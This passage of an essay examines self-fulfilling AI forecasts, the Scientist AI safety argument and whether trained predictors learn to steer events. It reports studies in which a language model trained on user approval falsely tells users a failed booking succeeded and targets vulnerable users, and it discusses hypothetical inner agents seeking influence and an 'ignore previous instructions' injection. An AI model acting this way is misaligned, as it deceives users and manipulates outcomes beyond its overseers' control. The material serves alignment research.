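If randomly initialised, untrained networks are grouped so that those in each group have nearly the same score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C_bad limits how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

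Accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, yet training is good at finding them, so the rarity of dangerous networks would be little evidence by itself that training avoids them. Sorting networks by score makes it possible to compare those with similar scores and check whether training favours the dangerous ones for some reason other than accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to pass 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all, making 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error occurred in 1% of networks and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

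The authors call this calculation illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Still, correlated errors are the most obvious threat to the argument, because a single network produces all the harm estimates. If one blind spot, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence as harmful, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be 1%. The authors accept in an appendix that dangerous networks may be much less rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the training score.

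The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. Training has no direct signal that distinguishes dangerous networks from others with the same score, but it could still favour them by accident if features that help a network during training also tend to accompany dangerous errors. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect, and the proof then takes a few lines of algebra.

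In practice, researchers cannot calculate either factor directly. They could disprove a claim that R_shell is tiny by finding many dangerous networks with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", but those conditions include the small values that the argument depends on.

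The safety case also requires the honest posterior to be safe with the guardrail in place. Checking each answer separately is not enough, because small risks from many answers could add up to a large one. The theorem measures danger using the posterior's estimates. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, those estimates will not reflect it, and a predictor that causes the resulting harm may not count as dangerous.

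For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that does not need it. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. However, this result gives no protection against a dangerous predictor that appears earlier in training.

### Open problems and outside criticism

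Bengio and colleagues have requirements for the sorting software but no finished method. Sorting mistakes could be serious, because if the software labelled a false measurement as a fact, training would treat it as true. The researchers think sorting would help against hostile instructions hidden in text, because the system would record "ignore previous instructions" only as something that someone wrote. An attack on the sorting software itself could get around this protection.

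Explanation traces cover only what a system can put into words. A network might encode other beliefs in its internal numbers, so the paper only partly addresses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The paper argues that a hidden goal would still have to cause coordinated errors to do serious harm. That argument depends on the assumptions behind the bound.

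The guarantee also covers only one predictor at a time. If two companies used Scientist AI to forecast the same bank, each system would have to predict what the other would publish, and their scaffolds might use different definitions of harm. The paper leaves such interactions to future work.

The safety proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A user who is refused an answer about the toxin could ask about X, Y and Z separately. The design allows the guardrail to take earlier questions into account but doesn't require it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might be safe if users could ask only for facts and could not ask how people or other agents would behave. Taken literally, the second limit would rule out asking whether depositors will start a bank run.

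Some outside critics doubt the whole approach. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay that predates the June paper, argues that a successful system would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as an AI agent. A commenter on the essay objects that a system that never interacts with its environment would index existing knowledge but could not do science. Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is that the scaffold could run searches and use tools while the predictor's training stays separate from the results of its actions. But the more the scaffold does, the more the system's safety depends on a part their proof does not cover.

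*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs independent verification and operational controls. This seems right because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a case in which a different guardrail's harm forecast influenced behaviour. An AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video planned to file a dispute, and the guardrail predicted zero risk. The agent took this to mean that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead. Scientist AI's scaffold could hide the risk figure and only allow or block an action, but an agent might take permission to mean the same thing.

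LawZero's July announcement proposes experiments but reports no results. In one test described in the paper, researchers would ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then check whether the answers stay consistent when they paraphrase or translate the questions. In another, they would further train an existing language model on sorted data.

According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, LawZero has raised about $35 million and plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail and later as an agent. Wiblin notes that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive. Adapting an existing model would make parts of the design easier to test, but that model would already have learned to imitate human text, and the safety argument applies to a predictor trained only on sorted data.

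## Whether predictors must be open, or a tested record is enough

LawZero's scaffold would calculate how each possible forecast would affect the bank, but its operator could keep those figures secret. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that an operator with this kind of influence has a duty to explain it to the people affected. Others think that people can justifiably rely on a predictor that has passed good tests, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers.

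### The argument for openness

The argument has four steps:

1. People act on predictions.
2. Where predictions have influence, accuracy alone does not show that they did no harm.
3. Where several forecasts would each come true, picking one is a choice of outcome.
4. The people affected need to know who made that choice and on what grounds.

The first step is easy to accept, though people may act on a prediction for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, by King and Mertens, lists several such reasons, including deference to an institution, herd instinct and the lack of any other forecast. The depositors run when a trusted predictor publishes 0.60, without needing to know where that figure came from. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses hiring, lending and insurance in *When AI Forecasts Become Self-Fulfilling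 (and Who This Hurts), w/ Carissa Véliz*, an episode of the AI-Curious podcast. She regards predictions about people as far more ethically fraught than predictions about things like the weather. People may take shelter when they read a storm forecast, but the forecast doesn't change the storm's path.

The earlier case of a hundred such banks, all given a forecast of 0.99, supports the second step. About 99 fail, as predicted, but only about 60 would have failed without a forecast. King and Mertens would call the forecast transformative for the other 39, because it changed what happened to them. For the 60, it may have been operative, meaning that the run caused the failure, although something else would have caused it anyway. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. A record of accuracy reveals neither kind of influence. A comparison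 with banks that received no forecast would reveal the 39 extra failures, but not the runs on banks that would have failed anyway.

The third step also holds in the bank case, where accuracy doesn't determine whether to publish 0.05 or 0.99. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* reports an objection to forecasters making such choices. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard hold that influencing the world is never a legitimate purpose for a scientific model, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which outcome is desirable. This is a good reason not to let the predictor's developers make the choice. But somebody still has to make it, because publishing nothing also affects the outcome, resulting in about 60 failures.

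The fourth step is a moral claim that the first three do not prove. Someone could agree that the regulator chooses an outcome and still think that depositors have no right to hear about it. King and Mertens support the claim by showing how easily everyone involved can deny responsibility. If the bank fails, its forecasters can reply that they only predicted the failure, and the regulator can reply that it only passed on a forecast. Both treat the failure as something outside their influence, an error that King and Mertens call a process mistake. They think current business practice makes this mistake more likely, and they criticise a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises companies to separate their statistics experts from the managers who use the results. That separation can leave nobody who sees the whole process and can notice that the forecast caused the failure.

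### What an open predictor would report

Before anything was published, an open predictor would give the regulator three estimates of the bank's chance of failure: 0.60 if the regulator publishes nothing, 0.05 if it publishes 0.05, and 0.99 if it publishes 0.99. A named official would choose among these options without a recommendation from the predictor, write down the reason, and answer for the choice later.

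LawZero's design lets audited code decide what to publish, which requires someone to define harm in advance. An official can weigh considerations that nobody wrote into the code, such as whether calming depositors would only help a reckless bank survive until it owed more. An official can make this decision for one large bank but would be too slow to make it for thousands of loan applicants a day, so routine forecasts would still need a written rule. The official also needs honest forecasts about options that nobody will try. The work on decision rules showed that a predictor that gained from easy questions could misreport those options.

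Van Basshuysen divides responsibility for scientific forecasts and models using the idea of performative power. In machine learning, this term measures how much the operator of a predictor can use it to change people's outcomes or behaviour. The power of a scientific forecast or model depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it is relevant to what they do. Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for their forecasts, including harmful effects they could foresee. Responsibility for how powerful the forecasts become falls more widely, on universities, journals, the press and political institutions, because a single scientist can rarely control that power.

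He also denies that influence is bad in itself. He is concerned about forecasts that have more influence than their evidence justifies. This suggests a sensible limit on the duty to disclose. A predictor that newspapers quote every week should disclose much more to depositors than a blogger with ten readers, who can't start a run by predicting that the bank will fail and so has no influence worth reporting.

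The four steps support influence transparency and disclosure of who chose, neither of which requires anyone to look inside the predictor. The best-known case for model transparency rests on a different worry, that explanations of complex models can mislead. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes, which are models whose workings nobody can read. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distinction behind her advice, between models simple enough for people to read directly and complex models whose output a second tool explains only approximately. At the bank, an approximate explanation might mention low cash reserves when the complex model had mostly relied on something else, and the regulator would then correct the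 wrong problem.

Rudin's advice is easy to follow when a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that this sometimes happens. The advice is much harder to follow for the AI forecasters now on sale. Nobody can read a large language model as they can read a short formula, so her advice, taken strictly, would exclude such models from high-stakes decisions.

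### The case for a tested record

The opposing view is that a tested record is enough, because people already rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because experience showed that it worked. More generally, reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe the process.

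In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that validated accuracy can justify relying on a medical AI system without an explanation of its recommendations. London recounts that designers of older expert systems wanted a system to justify its recommendations from a causal model of the field and a set of accepted principles. Modern machine learning often gains accuracy by giving up that kind of justification.

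The comparison with human judgement strengthens London's case. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate the value of actuarial methods, which calculate a risk from statistics. Insisting on a human decision with reasons may therefore lead to a worse decision. If an opaque test misses 5% of cancers and a readable one misses 10%, the readable test would miss fifty more in every thousand patients with cancer.

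Defenders of readable models reply that a prediction helps a patient only if doctors interpret it correctly and patients accept it, so the more accurate model may not produce better results. This is possible, but it needs evidence in each case. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) cites work by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which explanation methods that looked helpful in simplified tests showed no benefit in realistic ones.

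London's view is convincing for many uses of a predictor. When a model reads an X-ray, its answer cannot change whether the bone is broken, so comparing its answers with the facts is a fair test. This comparison becomes a problem when the answer can change what the tester later observes.

### When a good record proves nothing

To illustrate the problem, King and Mertens describe police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots. A software fault has made the predictions random, but nobody knows this. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. Another sends the usual number but rotates them so that everyone shares the hard postings. A third keeps officers away to spare them stress.

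In an invented example, every area has ten offences a week. Officers record three with normal patrols, six with extra patrols and one when they mostly stay away.

| What the captain does | Offences recorded in predicted hotspots | Offences recorded elsewhere | How the predictions look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends extra officers | 6 | 3 | Accurate |
| Sends the usual number | 3 | 3 | No better than chance |
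| Keeps officers away | 1 | 3 | Wrong |

All three captains received equally worthless predictions, but only the second and third have a reason to complain. King and Mertens describe the first captain's situation as "errors without error signals". Her officers changed the amount of crime recorded without changing the amount committed. A forecast can thus appear to come true by changing how people measure the outcome. The same could happen at the bank if a supervisor who expected it to fail became quicker to declare it insolvent.

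The first captain will probably trust the system more next month. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop, and it can reinforce whatever made someone believe the prediction in the first place, including prejudice. The captain can act on the predictions more and more even if the system is never retrained on the distorted data and its predictions stay just as bad.

In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress, but they had chosen these pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the others, though psychologists have disputed the size of the effect. Anyone who checked the test's predictions against the results would have concluded that the test worked.

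Reliabilists can reply that such a record was never a proper test. The random choice of names revealed that the prediction at the school was self-fulfilling, and a similar comparison would reveal the same about the hotspot system. King and Mertens agree that controlled studies can reveal self-fulfilling predictions, but note that people often need a forecast before anyone has time to run such a study.

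De Unánue and Sobrino reply that institutions should judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation was doing before, which changes what a tested record has to contain. Their example is a system meant to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. In its evaluation, the system produced a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court service's existing rule for setting priorities. Nobody had to understand the model to see this. Such a record includes the comparison that a measure of accuracy leaves out, and publishing it is a form of influence transparency. On the question of harm, the two sides can therefore largely agree that a tested record can be enough if the test covers the effects of using the predictor.

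The bank regulator could publish 0.05 for some randomly chosen banks, publish nothing for others and compare the results, but it could not ethically publish 0.99 to see how many banks collapsed. The third figure in the open predictor's report would always be an estimate, and someone would have to examine the assumptions behind it.

A record of effects also doesn't settle who should choose among them. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* (2025) argues that a series of problems stands between a decision-maker's good grounds for relying on machine learning and a justification that the public could accept. De Unánue and Sobrino assign the choice of objectives to the people with a stake in the result, not to technicians. Who chooses hardly matters when everyone wants the bank to survive, but it matters a great deal for a treaty to slow down AI, because supporters and opponents would want opposite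 forecasts to come true.

### What people do with a model they can see

People may also make worse decisions when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York flat prices with a model's help.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and adds up the results. In the first experiment, some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour between those four came from how the researchers presented the model.

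For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box, even though on average everyone would have done better by copying the model.

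The last flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was a test of whether participants could catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see how much the model added for bathrooms corrected the estimate less than those who could not (p = 0.003).

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the model on correcting the big mistake |
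|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 999 | Participants gave their own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants received a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a plain warning removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. They recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until they ask to see them.

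*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with visible detail. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical data. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the data. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

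| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

People became more willing to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad, when the two verdicts agreed, even though agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not change their behaviour. Overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and only because the advice was usually right. If the advice had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made decisions worse. Written explanations did improve accuracy, but again there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Participants in every group did worse than if they had always followed the AI.

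Bohlen and colleagues studied 280 people who forecast bicycle rentals and could choose to use a model's forecasts. Showing people charts of how the model worked hardly changed the share who chose to use it (63.9% with the charts, 60.2% without). Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised the share from 51.1% to 73.9%. The charts may have slightly reduced people's errors, but the study was too small to tell.

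These results count against showing a model's workings to every user by default. They are weaker evidence about inspectors, because the participants were members of the public making quick decisions for small payments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they themselves used the visible model to find its weakness. They saw that it added a large sum for each bathroom and invented flats that would exploit this. An inspector with time to look for faults can do the same, but a user with twelve flats to price probably won't. Some kinds of detail may help ordinary users too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but showing sources, which readers can check without understanding the model, made them rely less on the incorrect ones.

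Acceptance is one of the three things a forecast's power depends on, so a display that makes a forecast more convincing also makes it more influential. In the bank example, if a detailed explanation persuades more depositors to believe a published forecast of 0.60, more of them will withdraw their money. Model transparency without influence transparency could therefore increase the harm. None of these experiments tested this, because the participants' decisions could not change the price of a flat or a car.

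### Gaming and secrets

People who know how a model works can also change their behaviour to suit it. Suppose the predictor relies heavily on the cash a bank holds on the last day of each quarter. A bank that learns this can borrow cash overnight, report a healthy figure and return the money in the morning. Its real finances are no better, but the predictor might now publish a 0.30 chance of failure instead of 0.60. That would calm depositors, and the real chance would fall to 0.05. The predictor's record would not show the trick, because a bank with a low forecast would have survived. The bank would also have learned that it can take the same risks next year.

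Some reactions to a known model are real improvements. If the predictor rewards a bank for having more capital to absorb losses, a bank that raises capital becomes safer. Disclosure does the least harm when a model relies on causes of safety that are hard to fake. If it relies on signals that are merely convenient, the operator has a reason to withhold the details from banks, but not from an inspector who could judge whether those signals are too easy to fake.

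A predictor may have used confidential reports, such as news that a bank's largest borrower has stopped paying, and publishing that evidence could itself start a run on the bank. The company that built the predictor also has methods it doesn't want competitors to copy. Both are reasons to limit who sees the model, but a confidential inspection can largely address them. Later sections cover laws and audit schemes that might provide for such inspections.

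Influence transparency avoids much of this difficulty because the figures 0.60, 0.05 and 0.99 do not reveal the predictor's design or which evidence the bank would need to manipulate. But a trader who had bet on the bank's failure would learn from them that one convincing report above the depositors' threshold could make the bank fail. For a fragile bank, the figures are as sensitive as the evidence behind them, at least while the danger lasts.

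But a regulator cannot rely on secrecy for long. Van Basshuysen cites Karl Popper's point that others can reproduce a prediction its author wanted to keep private, and so cause the effects the author hoped to avoid. This took expertise in Popper's day, but an AI forecast now costs a few dollars, so any worried depositor can buy one. If many systems trained on similar data give similar forecasts, they can together cause a bank run even if none of them has much influence alone. Van Basshuysen calls such a group of forecasts a "tyranny of the majority" when they are poorly founded. A regulator that discloses only its own forecast's influence would leave out this joint influence.

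### When the disclosure changes the outcome

A published note about influence is also a public forecast, and depositors will react to it. According to van Basshuysen, Oskar Morgenstern raised the general problem in 1928. A forecaster publishes a prediction about the economy, businesses adjust their plans, and the prediction turns out false. If the forecaster issued a corrected prediction, businesses would adjust to that too, and so on without end.

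The usual answer is to publish a fixed point, a forecast that needs no correction because it already accounts for how people will react to it. If a note accompanies the forecast, the regulator has to find a figure that is still correct after depositors read and react to both.

Suppose the note says the bank is safe only while its depositors stay calm. The table shows two ways they might react, again with invented numbers.

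| What depositors read | Real chance of failure if the note worries some of them | Real chance of failure if the note causes panic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 without the note | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 with the note | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 with the note | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 with the note | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the note only worries some depositors, the regulator can be completely open and still correct by publishing 0.20 and adjusting the note to match. But about fifteen more banks in a hundred would fail than if it had published 0.05 without the note. If the note causes panic, the only correct figure the regulator can publish with it is 0.99, and almost all the banks that openness was meant to protect would fail.

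King and Mertens argue that a fully informed group cannot deliberately make a prediction fulfil itself. Once everyone knows that the forecaster chose a figure because announcing it would make it true, the announcement is no longer a prediction but a step towards bringing the result about. Depositors who realised this might ignore the announcement.

The announcement could still work for bank deposits. A depositor who expects the others to stay calm has little reason to withdraw, even if she knows exactly why the regulator published 0.05. The announcement would then work like a decision about which side of the road to drive on, which people have good reason to follow even when they understand it. King and Mertens are probably right that "prediction" is the wrong word for this. The regulator has plainly made a choice, which supports the third step of the argument and is a reason to record the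 announcement as a choice.

The regulator can avoid much of the damage by disclosing different things at different times. It can publish its rule in advance, such as announcing the correct forecast with the fewest expected failures. The predictor must then estimate how depositors who know this rule will react. The official sees the three figures before choosing, and the public sees them once the danger has passed. A depositor whose bank was among the 5% that failed might object that she would have withdrawn her money if she had known everything. The regulator could answer that warning only her would have been unfair to the others, and that warning everyone would have made the loss far more likely.

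Any official who made a mistake could abuse that answer by claiming that the truth would cause a panic. The release date therefore has to be fixed beforehand, and someone other than the official who made the choice should control any extension.

### Forecasts that nobody can test

The reliabilist answer depends on comparing many similar cases. A hospital can compare thousands of patients with and without a model's predictions, but nobody can run a randomised trial on a treaty between the United States and China. A forecast of such an event can still have a large influence, and neither a record of accuracy nor a record of effects can show in time whether the forecast deserves that influence. People therefore have to judge it mostly by the evidence and reasoning behind it.

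Van Basshuysen describes a case of this kind from economics. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies consistently shrank in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in several countries used the result to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis, and other economists published studies that seemed to confirm it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several methodological flaws in the original paper, which seriously undermined the result.

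How much the paper contributed to the cuts is uncertain, and van Basshuysen leaves the question open. The reputation of the paper's authors and the apparent agreement of other experts had both suggested that it was right, and the error was found only because an outsider could check the calculations. By then governments had been citing the figure for about three years.

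## Whether trained predictors learn to steer events

Many of the arguments so far assume that a predictor rewarded for accuracy might learn to steer events. The predictor may reason that influencing events would improve its score, or training may favour forecasts that influence events in this way without any such reasoning. Both count as steering here. Whether training produces predictors that steer is a factual question, and the answer depends largely on what they are trained on.

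### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

In October 2019 Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine can predict almost anything. Its staff disagree about what the machine will do. An intern notices that several different forecasts might each come true if the machine made them, so it must somehow select one. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what has happened, and that the answers might keep changing without ever reaching a forecast that comes true. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit from causing a surprise that only they predicted. Demski later wrote that he was not confident in any of these views.

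John Maxwell replied that a predictor would not steer by default. If its data include facts about itself, it looks for patterns in them as it would in any other facts. It also cannot take its own answer into account before producing it. Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who believes a company will still be overvalued in a month, then realises that saying so would make investors sell. The analyst then looks for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. That search is an extra step that ordinary prediction does not include.

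One commenter objected that training favours simple models. A predictor with plenty of data about itself could represent its way of predicting twice, once to make predictions and once as part of the world, but using the same machinery for both would be simpler. The predictor would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell doubted this because most training data contain no information about the model being trained.

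A more important objection was that if a predictor makes live forecasts and training reinforces whatever scores well, training will favor predictors that find self-fulfilling forecasts. The disagreement was mostly about the training method. Maxwell answered that this setup sounded like reinforcement learning, and that he had been thinking of a system that learns from a fixed set of examples.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described ways in which a predictor with no self-knowledge could still make a self-fulfilling forecast. For example, it might believe that another forecaster is always right, and make its own forecasts by revising a story about the future until the story is consistent. In the original bank example, a story in which the trusted forecaster publishes 0.60 is inconsistent, because the real chance would then be 0.99.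 The predictor changes the figure to 0.99, which makes the story consistent. Repeated use could also produce a self-fulfilling forecast. If operators keep asking the same question, and each time the data include the last answer and people's reaction to it, the answers may change until they reach a fixed point.

Maxwell conceded in the discussion that the first route was not certain. Neither route favors 0.99 over 0.05. The result depends on the predictor's starting figure, as it does with a stopped gradient.

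### Drift without intent

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, offered a simple model in the same discussion. A predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B, at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, much as a language model samples its next word. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for the effect of its announcements, and tries to estimate B's frequency as if it were fixed.

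If the predictor announces B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency

f′ = 0.01(1 − f) + f,

which is higher than f unless f is already 1. The predictor learns the new frequency, announces B more often, and so raises the frequency again. With each update, the share of announcements that are A shrinks by 1%.

| Updates so far | How often it announces B | How often B then happens |
|---|---|---|
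| 0 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 97.6% |

The predictor aims for accuracy throughout and never selects B for its effects. It ends up always announcing B because announcements of B come true slightly more often than announcements of A. A predictor that selected its announcements to maximize its score would also end up always announcing B, so the trend in outcomes cannot show whether a predictor is drifting or steering.

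The drift goes all the way to B only because announcing B guarantees that B happens. If announcing B raised its chance from 30% to 40%, the frequency of B would settle at one-third. The table also assumes that the predictor replaces its old estimate with the latest frequency at each update. Kosoy's predictor learns from its whole history and would drift far more slowly. To halve the share of announcements that are A, it would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data as it began with, which is more than any predictor will ever have. If announcing A led to B 20% of the time instead of 1%, it would need about 32 times as much. Drift is therefore a practical concern mainly where developers retrain on recent data, or where one forecast is much more self-fulfilling than another.

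Kosoy added the more worrying possibility that some hypotheses inside a powerful predictor might behave like agents, forecasting accurately to gain influence and then making one forecast designed to cause lasting harm. If that forecast came true, the predictor would give the hypothesis even more weight. This is an inner alignment failure, and the experiments below do not test for it.

### Learners that exploit shifts they cause

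Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the best-known experiments on this question. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they studied learners that can improve their performance by changing their own future data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. They tested which training methods keep the incentive hidden.

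Researchers built two small tests of whether trained predictors learn to steer events. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so its best forecast for each is 0. But if its forecast for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

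| Agent's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to care only about the current round, so it should always defect. An agent that learns to cooperate is giving up reward now to get more in later rounds, which its training was supposed to prevent.

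Learners trained with ordinary gradient training passed both tests, but those trained with population-based training often failed. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The performance measure was the same as in ordinary training, so the change in behaviour came from the selection step. Treutlein and Hudson warn of the same danger in keeping whichever training settings give the lowest total penalty.

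These results largely answer the question that divided Maxwell and his critics. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number that set its chance of defecting, so it could not have represented itself, its future or the effects of its actions. Selection still led it to invest. A predictor needs some model of its influence to plan how to use it, but it can learn to steer events without one if the training process selects for the results of that influence.

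Failures also occurred without selection among a population of learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating. The agent failed only when the researchers chose particular starting conditions; otherwise it always learned to defect.

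Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there, which may be a competitor. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

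Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where a recommender learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more than training without it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, perhaps because the copies had grown so different that a learner moved between them faced a new task each time. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so testing a weak predictor might not reveal a problem that a stronger one would have.

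### Language models trained for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that language models can also learn to exploit their influence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error. The model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. The training method found new behaviour only by random sampling, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

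The model could also target particular people. When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

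This is evidence about predictors only by analogy. The model's reward came from users' approval, so it only had to persuade them. A forecaster graded on outcomes has to change an event through readers who may ignore it, and it may not receive its grade for months. Training would therefore give it a weaker and noisier signal. In the closest parallel, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers arranged for those who tried it to enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

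The 2% result is useful for designing tests because a forecaster might steer only on the few questions where its readers can change the outcome, and its average behaviour would then look normal.

### What current forecasters learn from

Developers now routinely train forecasters by reinforcement learning, mostly on questions that have already been resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model using a proper scoring rule and improved its Brier score by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web, limited to material published before each question's cutoff date. After training on about 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, it scored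 about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly 5% of the cost.

This training gives a predictor no incentive to steer events, because the events are already over. It can still make forecasts too extreme, which could be mistaken for steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A predictor that steers may exaggerate in the same way, as in the example of the second bank.

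A forecast can sometimes influence the outcome of a live question, unlike that of a question about the past. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects live questions every evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A model searches the web and gives a probability. The next evening, the system looks up what happened, calculates the reward and updates the model. The paper doesn't describe publishing the forecasts, and no forecast could change the weather in Dallas. But if a company sold its forecasts to traders and trained on the results in this way, the model could earn reward by influencing events.

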